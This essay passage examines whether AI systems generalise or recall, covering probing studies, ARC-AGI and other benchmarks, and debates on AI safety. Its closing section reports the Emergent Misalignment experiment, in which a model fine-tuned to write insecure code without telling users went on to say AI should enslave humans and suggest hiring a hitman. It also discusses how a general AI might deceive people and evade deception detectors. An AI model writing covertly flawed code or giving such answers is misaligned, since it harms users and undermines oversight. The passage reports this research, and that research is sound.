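Researchers can compare a network that does arithmetic with known procedures, and they can check whether a network trained on a game keeps track of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network trained on lists of moves from Othello, in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs trapped between their own. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, and there are far too many possible games to memorise. It only had to predict legal next moves. The version that later researchers studied most was trained on games with random moves, so there was no strategy to learn.

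The researchers trained a probe, a small separate program, to identify what was on each square from the network's internal activity, and it largely succeeded. A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so they also altered the activity to represent a different disc on a square. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a simpler probe works if it labels each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white.

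Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks like this rely on the board when they learn something new. They gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1 and trained the network briefly on 100 examples. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to different move sequences that lead to the same position. Their transformer's preferred moves were legal 99.9% of the time, but on a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), it scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no earlier training on Othello did no worse, scoring 0.71 and 0.84. The transformer trained on Othello was especially likely to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves, which suggests it had learned mainly what it needed to predict those moves.

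Other results in the study are more favourable to the network. When it had to learn which player had more discs, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer trained from scratch. It also did better on two other questions about the board, so some of what it had learned about the board carried over. Random labels are a more unusual test, because nobody playing or studying the game would need to learn them.

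### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that had learned to predict the orbits of planets had also learned something like Newton's law of gravity. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, and his law applies to many things besides orbits.

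They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. It predicted positions in new systems extremely well. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of simply assuming the planet hadn't moved. They then trained it a little further to give the force on a planet, which according to Newton is proportional to

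m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> / r<sup>2</sup>

where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A program searched for a short formula that fitted the network's answers, and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't involve distance at all. When the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple learning method instead, the same search recovered Newton's law from its answers all five times.

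An orbit hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the network arguably couldn't have learned that mass from positions. Vafa and colleagues dealt with this by including two correct force values from each test system in the extra training. Those values are enough to determine the system's masses, leaving only the distance to account for, but the network still failed. A harder objection to answer is that the odd formulas needn't describe anything the network was computing. They are short summaries of its inaccurate predictions, so they show only that it didn't apply Newton's law to the new task.

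Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces, and asked it to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor, even though the models' training text contained a great deal of physics. The test covered only five solar systems, but it suggests that a model can be trained on text that states a law and still fail to recognise where the law applies.

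*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the first network failed partly because of how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training the network treated neighbouring positions as unrelated. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had only partly learned which bins were close together. Without accurate positions, it couldn't calculate the distances it needed to work out the force.

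They trained new transformers on ordinary coordinates for a single planet, adding noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to correct small errors. They also varied how many past positions each network could use, then probed its activity to find out what they could read from it.

| Past positions available | Variation in force explained | Variation in the ellipse's shape explained |
|---|---|---|
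| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because the step between them gives the planet's velocity:

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + (time step)<sup>2</sup> × acceleration towards the sun

Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units that make its acceleration 1. It is now at (1, 0), and 0.2 time units ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). For its next position, the formula gives a first coordinate of 2 − 0.980 − 0.04, or 0.980, and a second coordinate of 0.199, which matches the true position to three decimal places. With 100 positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse and predict the next position along it. The networks given more positions made better predictions because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise.

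The kind of law a network learned therefore depended on the input it received, and accurate prediction favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces. An ellipse is also a compact law, but it applies to fewer situations. If a second star came close, a network that followed ellipses would predict wrongly, as the fitted tide curve would after someone built a breakwater. Liu and colleagues expect a network that calculates forces to predict better in unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation. They relied on probes and didn't alter the networks' activity, so their evidence that the networks use forces or ellipses is weaker than the evidence for the five dials.

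### Whether rules of thumb can amount to intelligence

The mechanisms in these experiments range from memorised to law-like. The small network that had only memorised its sums is at one end, and the same network after grokking is at the other, along with the networks that learned laws of motion. The language models' arithmetic is somewhere between. A system may not need to be near the law-like end to be intelligent, since people aren't always near it either. Most adults have memorised that 6 plus 9 is 15, and someone adding 36 and 59 in their head may well notice that the total is a bit under 100 and ends in 5. Levesque's Book B also relies on a small table of sums.

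Block asked for a certain richness of processing, which could come from many simple rules working together or from one elegant rule. The dials are more elegant than the bag of heuristics, but the network that has them can do far less. General intelligence seems to depend less on elegance than on whether a system can use its rules in new combinations, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it used a stored sum to date a journal article. It also seems to depend on whether the system can switch to a more careful method when its rules of thumb aren't good enough, as a person or a language model can by writing out a sum in columns.

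Nobody can infer how a whole model works from how it does a few sums. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain a one-layer network trained on a single task, while a language model has dozens of layers and may use a different kind of mechanism for each task. It could, for example, add by rules of thumb and still follow a systematic method in a proof.

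## How AI systems do on problems they have not seen

Researchers can trace how a language model does a few sums, but not yet how it does most other tasks. Testing it on new problems gives more practical evidence of whether it is only recalling answers. A pupil who has memorised the answers to last year's exam will do well on the same paper but badly on a new one.

Published tests are weak evidence of how models do on new problems, because models train on much of the internet, which often includes the questions and their answers. An examiner can keep the questions secret, though a secret question may still be very similar to a published one. Changing a familiar question shows whether a model relies on its exact wording or numbers. A model cannot have memorized the answer to a problem that nobody has solved.

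### Finding a rule from two or three examples

Chollet designed his ARC puzzles so that preparing answers in advance would be little help. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a very small puzzle in the same style, with letters for colours and dots for empty squares:

| Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | New case |
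|---|---|---|---|---|
| · R · | · · · | B · · | · · · | · G · |
| · · · | · · · | · B · | · · · | · R · |
| B · · | B R · | · · · | B B · | B · · |

In both examples, the coloured squares drop to the bottom. The new case has a green square above a red one, which neither example had. Someone who thinks of the squares as falling objects will leave the green one resting on the red one. The rule "copy each column's colour into the bottom row" also fits both examples, but it doesn't cover a column with two colours.

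Real ARC puzzles use ten colours and grids of up to 30 by 30 squares. Even a three-by-three grid can be filled in a billion ways, so guessing won't work, and no table could cover every possible puzzle.

The first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, came out in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs contests that give entrants little computing power. During the 2024 contest, the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). OpenAI's o3 reached 76% that December using far more computation. Leading models scored 98.5% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

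ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles often combine several rules or change a rule depending on the context. IntuitionLabs says humans solve 100% of the tasks, meaning each task was solved by at least two of the people tested. The average participant scored about 60%.

The best contest entry of 2025 scored 24% at 20 cents per task, according to ARC Prize (2025). That December, a start-up called Poetiq used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to score 75% on the published puzzles for under $8 each, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won the contest with 91.25%. The system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8%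 in November.

A system doesn't have to be big to make some progress on these puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a network with 76 million parameters that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. GPT-3 had over 2,000 times as many parameters. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the published puzzles, for $0.000035 each. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples. Its designers built in ideas about shapes and objects to guide the search, so some of the credit for the score belongs to them, as with a chess program.

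### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People with no preparation solved all 135 games. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the best AI model at launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%.

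The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)<sup>2</sup>

up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets 1%. At the launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. Thinking is free, but trying things out is not, so pressing every button in every position earns almost nothing.

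The scores below depend heavily on what information a model could keep between moves. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. In the other setup, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and software condenses the record when it gets long.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Keeping its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
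| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 38.3% comes from OpenAI's own test, which The Decoder describes in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It isn't strictly comparable with the 7.8%, since it is about five times as high and OpenAI says the change of settings tripled the score.

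The second setup seems the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. It also works the same way in every game. By contrast, researchers at Duke University gave Claude Opus 4.6 a setup written for one known game, and the model scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score depended heavily on the work of the people who wrote the setup.

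ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the notes that Astra wrote while playing. The notes used an invented shorthand for the positions of objects, the lengths of moving parts, the effect of each control and the next few moves. They are more like Beth's map of the town than Alice's lists of turns. Models can describe their own methods wrongly, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with addition. But in the standard setup Astra carried only these notes from one move to the next, so its play must have depended partly on them.

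The games used for the official scores are unpublished, and ARC Prize (2026) says that they "can't be memorized". A developer could still make thousands of similar games and train a model on them, so that the model would have practised for the test without having seen any of the official games.

A high score on one version has also been a poor predictor of the score on the next. In October 2026, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Today's leading systems may also score much lower on the fourth version, which ARC Prize plans to launch in early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas. ARC Prize does not consider Astra's score proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals.

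### What the computation costs

ARC Prize spent about $18,800 on the run in which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Because 25 of the 135 games are public, the run covered at most 110 hidden games and cost an average of at least $171 per game. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 for each game they tried and another $5 if they completed it. By this comparison, the model cost at least nine times as much per game as a person.

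On Chollet's measure of intelligence, that expense doesn't directly lower Astra's score, because electricity is neither built-in knowledge nor experience. Experience in these games means actions, and Astra used fewer than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It therefore learned very efficiently from the games themselves. It is harder to say how much it already knew, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of its training was relevant. If it had practised on many similar games, its score would be lower.

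Someone who agrees with Newell and Simon that intelligence avoids search would also count the computation a system uses. Suppose two systems solve a game in 40 actions, but one considers 1,000 possible rules and the other considers a million. The two could score equally on Chollet's measure, while Newell and Simon would have reason to prefer the first. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost because ARC Prize considers efficiency part of intelligence.

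Heavy computation was a bigger reason for doubt in 2024, when o3 used 172 times as much to raise its score from 76% to 88% on the first puzzles. Astra, by contrast, scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of effort when it kept its reasoning. The highest level cost the least, about $17,300, while the run with no extra reasoning cost about $23,500. Thinking more before each move seems to have saved work later.

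Prices are only a rough guide. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, which would make Astra about 250,000 times as expensive. But this compares Astra's full commercial price with only the energy cost of the brain.

### Familiar problems with something changed

ARC puzzles are meant to be unlike anything in a model's training. Other tests change details in problems that models usually get right, because a system that understands a problem about 12 apples should also be able to solve one about 17 pears. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple took 100 word problems from a well-known set of school mathematics questions and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers.

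Most of the models tested did worse on the new versions. GPT-4o's score fell by less than one percentage point, but some smaller models lost several. Part of this could be chance, because the score of a model that is right 95% of the time will typically vary by about two points from one set of 100 questions to another. Larger numbers also make the arithmetic harder.

Adding an irrelevant fact to a problem had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185. Phi-3-mini, a small model, scored about 66 percentage points lower on problems of this type, and o1-preview, then among the strongest models, scored 17.5 points lower.

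School problems rarely contain useless facts, so a pupil might also assume that the five small kiwis mattered. That makes the mistake more understandable, but it also supports the researchers' point, because a solver who looks for a use for every number is relying on how people write exercises, and that habit will fail on problems that are not exercises.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, also at Apple, tested models on longer and longer versions of the same puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so seven disks need 127 and ten need 1,023. Models trained to reason did better than ordinary ones at medium lengths, but both types failed completely beyond a certain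 length. Giving the reasoning models the correct procedure hardly helped. They also began to write less as the puzzles neared the length at which they failed, though they had room to write more.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which names Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. Lawsen later said the paper had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but some of its objections were sound. The tallest towers needed more moves than the models had room to write down. Some versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, had no solution, so no model could have passed. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves, they could write one for a tower of 15 disks.

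Small errors also add up. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete the puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks but only 36% of the time with ten. With 15 disks, its chance is less than one in 100 trillion. A sudden collapse in the score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the method.

Slips and lack of room don't explain all the failures. On the river puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong within about five moves, even in the version with three pairs of people, which takes only 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the larger river puzzles are rare online, so the model may not have seen many. If so, it did well on the tower puzzle partly because that puzzle is famous.

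The models of 2026 can manage much longer chains of exact steps, at least when something catches their mistakes. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. They wrote the proof for Lean, a program that checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The model or its user therefore has to find and repair any errors. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*.

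Some models still had trouble in 2026 with problems that combined rules in new ways. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on a private test of such problems, although Opus 5 held the record on ARC-AGI-3 at the time.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Examiners know the answers to every test so far, so something close to those answers may have been in the training text. That can't be true of a problem nobody had solved. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Within weeks, though, people had substantially improved on it.

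Ten more results followed that summer. One concerned a question about quantum games. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen (2026) recalls working on that question for a couple of years as a graduate student. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a single unreleased model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

Subhash Khot proposed that conjecture in 2002. It concerns networks in which each link has a rule that fixes the colour of the point at one end once you choose the colour of the point at the other. Suppose there are two colours and three points, A, B and C. A and B must match, B and C must match, and A and C must differ. No colouring obeys all three rules, but it is easy to obey two. If all the rules in a network are compatible, it is easy to find a colouring that obeys them, because you can colour one point and follow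 the rules from there.

The Unique Games Conjecture says that colouring a network according to a set of rules becomes very hard as soon as a few rules conflict. It says that, with enough colours, no efficient method can reliably distinguish networks in which some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from networks in which no colouring obeys even 1%. This assumes, as most researchers do, that a large family of famously hard problems has no efficient solution. According to the article *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018), a proof would establish the best possible efficient algorithm for every problem that involves satisfying as many constraints as possible, such as seating wedding guests. The papers it describes had taken researchers about halfway to a proof, 16 years after the conjecture was proposed.

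Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the AI proof contains a completely new construction. If she is right, a central part of the proof was not available to copy. This counts against the objection that, even if the whole proof wasn't stored, the model only joined up stored parts. The model certainly did some of that, since all mathematicians use known results.

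The result is very strong evidence against the idea that language models only look up answers, because a table could contain the proof only if someone, or something, had already found it. It is weaker evidence of how often the model succeeds. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, usually with a single prompt, and that the 722 manuscripts fall into 372 groups. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made publishable progress on about 9% of the problems. No human mathematician could come close to that, but the famous successes are the best results from many attempts.

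Skill at research mathematics also didn't guarantee skill at simpler tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, yet it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the test's settings. They were part of the reason, but even with OpenAI's preferred settings, the model failed at most of what untrained people could do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this kind of unevenness strange intelligence.

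### Work without an answer key

A program can often check whether a proof is valid, but much of the work that people do has no such test. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, though.

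On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These faults would matter less in mathematics, where a checker rejects a bad attempt even if the model rates it highly. In a research report, the model has to identify weak or irrelevant material itself.

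*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. R&D World, describing what appears to be the same experiment, reports that each agent had six days and a budget of $3,000. The agents could review the literature, write code and run experiments, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses.

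The training that developers have used since 2024 probably explains some of this gap, because a correct answer is much easier to reward automatically than a good choice of question. Benchmarks also favour tasks that can be graded automatically. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is why benchmarks make AI look more capable than it is in daily use at OpenAI and Google.

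AI systems can also solve some unfamiliar problems outside mathematics. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. As far as Mollick could tell, nobody had published instructions for doing this. The model read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six games that worked the first time. Mollick calls the model "Jagged AGI" because it matches experts at many kinds of computer work but falls well short at others. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted.

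The proofs and the failed reports are less contradictory than they look, because they are evidence of different things. OpenAI's release shows the best a model can do across thousands of attempts, while Epoch AI measured how good the work was on each task. The models also differed, since OpenAI has not released the one that wrote the proofs. Epoch AI's employees have also had time to learn what the organisation considers a good report, so a talented newcomer might fall short at first too.

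The successes on new problems show that these systems do more than store answers, and they can handle a far wider range of problems than a chess engine can. Whether they are as general as people depends on how much weight we give to open-ended work, and on whether they could learn to do it as a newcomer would. A better test of that learning would give a model and a new employee the same feedback for several weeks and compare how much each improved. The early signs are poor, since the agents in the research experiment also struggled to use their reviewers' comments.

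## What the answer changes for AI safety

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have long argued about whether general intelligence is one compact ability or a large collection of narrow ones. If it is compact, improving it improves everything at once, and a single system could overtake people at most tasks before anyone could react. If it is a collection, developers have to improve the parts separately, so abilities should arrive over a longer period and in many systems, and small failures should give warning of larger ones.

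### Many small tools

The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known defender of the second picture. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he says that brains are smart because they contain many useful tools, none of them fully general. Most of his evidence comes from outside AI. The value of what companies and workers know comes mainly from many specific techniques, and only a little from the most general ones. Innovation follows a similar pattern. The speed of the best locomotive has risen in many steps since 1800, and the biggest steps account for a small part of the total increase.

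Hanson had argued with Yudkowsky about this for more than a decade. Yudkowsky thought one AI system might improve so fast that nobody could influence it afterwards, a scenario known as "foom". Hanson didn't rule it out, but thought Yudkowsky and others greatly overestimated its probability.

The disagreement affects how urgent safety work is. Suppose researchers expect human-level AI to take 200 years on average. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, the chance is one in 200 every year, or about 2.5% over the next five years. If it depends on thousands of small improvements, and researchers have made only half of them in 70 years, the chance over the next five years is close to zero. Hanson believed something like the second view. He put human-level AI at least a century away and thought a small group of safety researchers was enough for the time being. He compared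 building a field of AI safety so early to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war.

Human evolution is a difficult case for Hanson, because humans have transformed the planet and chimpanzees haven't, which suggests that humans have one big advantage. Hanson replies that the two brains have much the same architecture, and that modest improvements in watching, copying and speaking allowed people to accumulate knowledge over generations. But he also says that these improvements crossed a threshold, after which humans advanced rapidly. If so, intelligence could consist entirely of small parts and the last few could still make an enormous difference. Hanson said that evidence of important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains would influence him, as would examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system.

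### Services without a single agent

A collection of narrow systems might also cover every task without any one of them being general. Drexler (2019) called this arrangement "comprehensive AI services" in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Each system performs a task, such as translating a document or designing a machine part, and some systems develop new ones. If no service reads old maps, the development services can build one. The whole collection could eventually do anything a person can, though no single system would pursue its own goals across the whole world.

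Drexler thought that most writing about superintelligence confused learning with competence. People learn as they work, but a developer can stop training an AI system and then use its skills without further learning. A translation system can know a great deal about the world and still only translate. He also argued that a group of systems that compete with and criticise each other need not behave like one agent with one goal, even if each member is perfectly rational. He still saw risks, since these systems could help people build dangerous agents or cause harm directly.

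In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo agreed that AI services might replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single system could do them all. But he thought Drexler faced a dilemma, because powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, while weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

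One of Ngo's reasons is that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he couldn't see how one service would form that impression and pass it to another that wrote essays. People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services needed the same faculties, merging the services would be more efficient, especially if the merged system could pick up new tasks quickly.

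Something also has to decide which services to use. Ngo expected that a system able to run a long project this way would need broad knowledge of the world and long-term plans, the features Drexler's design was meant to avoid. Competition could remove people from the process too. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's advice, the company has little reason to keep one and may tell the system to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous.

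### Specialists that combine badly

Both sides of that argument assume that broad ability is achievable somehow. Stuart Armstrong's *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) considered the possibility that generalising is very hard. Researchers had expected general intelligence since the 1950s and had instead produced programs that played chess or won quiz shows. Armstrong still believed general intelligence was possible, but thought this record should make people less confident that it is.

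He illustrated the idea with three abilities (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100. A system's power is the three scores multiplied together, so a weakness in one reduces the value of the others. He then supposed that the first three designs below would take equal effort to build.

| Design | Scores | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
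| Extreme specialist | 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |
| Two extreme specialists, badly combined | 21, 21, 5 | 2,205 |
| Two extreme specialists, perfectly combined | 100, 100, 5 | 50,000 |

With these numbers, the extreme specialist is the most powerful system for the effort, and joining it to another specialist makes it slightly weaker unless the two work well together. Perfect cooperation, an extra case added here for comparison, would make the pair 20 times as powerful as either alone. Armstrong usually pictured a dangerous AI as a network of specialists, so its power would depend heavily on how well they could share what they know. In his example of planning a voyage of exploration, one specialist could advise on charming a king into funding it and another on inspecting a ship, but something would still have to decide how much time to spend on each.

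Wei Dai, a computer scientist who took part in the discussion, objected that people had learned chemical engineering and programming before evolution produced any species specialised for them. This suggests that a good way to get specialists is to make a generalist and let it specialise. Armstrong didn't find evolution very informative. Language models have since provided better evidence for Dai's view, because developers now routinely train a broad model first and then adapt it to particular jobs.

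### One method, or a way of finding methods

Another version of the question is whether any single method works well across most real problems. If none does, general intelligence might consist of many narrow methods and something that selects, combines or creates methods for each problem. Human vision partly fits this description, since damage to a particular region of the brain can leave people unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects.

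A collection of narrow methods could improve quickly if the system is good enough at creating new ones. Some people expect slow progress because a better method for forecasting the weather wouldn't help with forecasting elections, but this seems right only if the list of methods is fixed. Suppose a system needs 100 hours to learn each of 1,000 jobs. Halving its learning time would save 50,000 hours, even though it wouldn't improve any skill the system already has. Copies of an AI system can also learn different jobs at the same time and pool the results. The ability to create methods this well would itself be close to a compact general ability.

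The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis takes the compact view further and argues that generality is all or nothing. Ruthenis compares it to Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A machine either has this ability or lacks it, and a machine that has it can do far more than one that only just falls short. In Ruthenis's view, a mind has general intelligence if it can form a concept of anything, however unfamiliar, and use that concept to make plans.

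If this is right, nobody can build an AI that is a brilliant mathematician but incapable of scheming. Inventing a new field of mathematics requires handling unfamiliar concepts, and a system that can do that can also work out how to deceive people. Ruthenis also expects safety methods developed on earlier systems to fail once a system becomes general. For example, a tool that detects deception by watching particular parts of a network would miss a new form of deception that used other parts. Researchers might then have no opportunity to learn from their mistakes.

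Critics reply that Turing-completeness is too low a bar, as it was in Hassabis's comparison of the brain to a Turing machine. Ordinary computers already meet it, and adding general planning programs to them didn't produce anything like human ability. A planner's usefulness depends on how much it can do with limited time and memory, which is a matter of degree. Ruthenis allows that a newly general system might be weak at first, with older habits still producing most of its behaviour. This makes the theory harder to test, because a weak general system would look much like an advanced narrow one.

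### The forecasts in 2026

The leading AI systems of 2026 are broad language models that people use as agents. These agents work alone or in teams, and carry out long tasks with tools such as web browsers and code editors. None of the forecasts matches this exactly.

Hanson's timing looks much too slow, since AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. He also underestimated how much one general investment could achieve. If building a system for one job from scratch costs $1 billion, a hundred such systems cost $100 billion. If a company can instead spend $990 million on a general model and $10 million adapting it to each job, the first job still costs $1 billion, but all hundred cost only $1.99 billion. Most of the progress then arrives at once with the general model, which Hanson considered unlikely. He has been closer to right in doubting that one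 system would leap ahead of all the others. Several companies have models of similar ability, and the smooth scaling results came from many incremental increases in size and data.

Drexler revisited his report in 2023, after GPT-4 came out. He thought its overall account still fitted well, because companies were using AI mainly to provide services. But he had imagined specialised systems for specialised work, and found that a single general technology could provide many services at once. He accepted that this weakened his argument that a unified agent would be more complicated to build. He also did not find it reassuring that language models could play the part of an agent with harmful goals if prompted to. He still saw no good reason to prefer a powerful unified agent, and expected people who misuse AI to be the main threat.

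Google DeepMind researchers have since developed a version of his idea. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general intelligence might first appear in a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general alone. In their example, one agent takes on a financial report and divides up the work. Others search for news, extract figures from company filings and run the calculations, and the first agent then writes the summary.

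Such a team would be hard to assess by testing its members separately. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems in a wide range of subjects that no member can solve alone. They also propose keeping agents in markets cut off from the open internet and having people check outputs before they affect anything outside those markets. Their case relied partly on the weaknesses of individual agents in 2025, some of which are now less serious. If one model can do every part of the report, dividing the work may save time or money without creating any new ability.

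Today's teams of AI systems often consist of copies of the same model with different instructions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it an open question how much such copies gain from working together. They may coordinate easily, but they are also likely to share faults, which matters for Drexler's hope that AI systems would check one another. Three checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 0.1% if they are independent, but still 10% if they are copies that all miss the same errors.

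The evidence on Ruthenis's view is mixed. In 2023, Ruthenis thought language models combined an enormous stock of known methods but couldn't create new ones. He also thought a system that could produce truly original research would be an existential threat. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture appears to contain an original construction, and no catastrophe followed. Models that prove hard theorems also still do poorly at open-ended research, which one would not expect if a single change had made them generally intelligent. But a system can be dangerous before it causes a disaster, and Ruthenis never claimed that disaster would follow at once.

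### What training on insecure code did

One hope behind Drexler's approach is that developers can keep a system's behaviour narrow by training it for one task. A 2025 experiment shows that this can fail when the system was broad to begin with. Jan Betley and colleagues first described the experiment in *Emergent Misalignment*, and gave a fuller account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, with no warning to the user.

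After training, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harmfulness. The trained model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. Its harmful answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that someone fed up with her husband hire a hitman. The more capable GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers about half the time, while weaker models almost never did.

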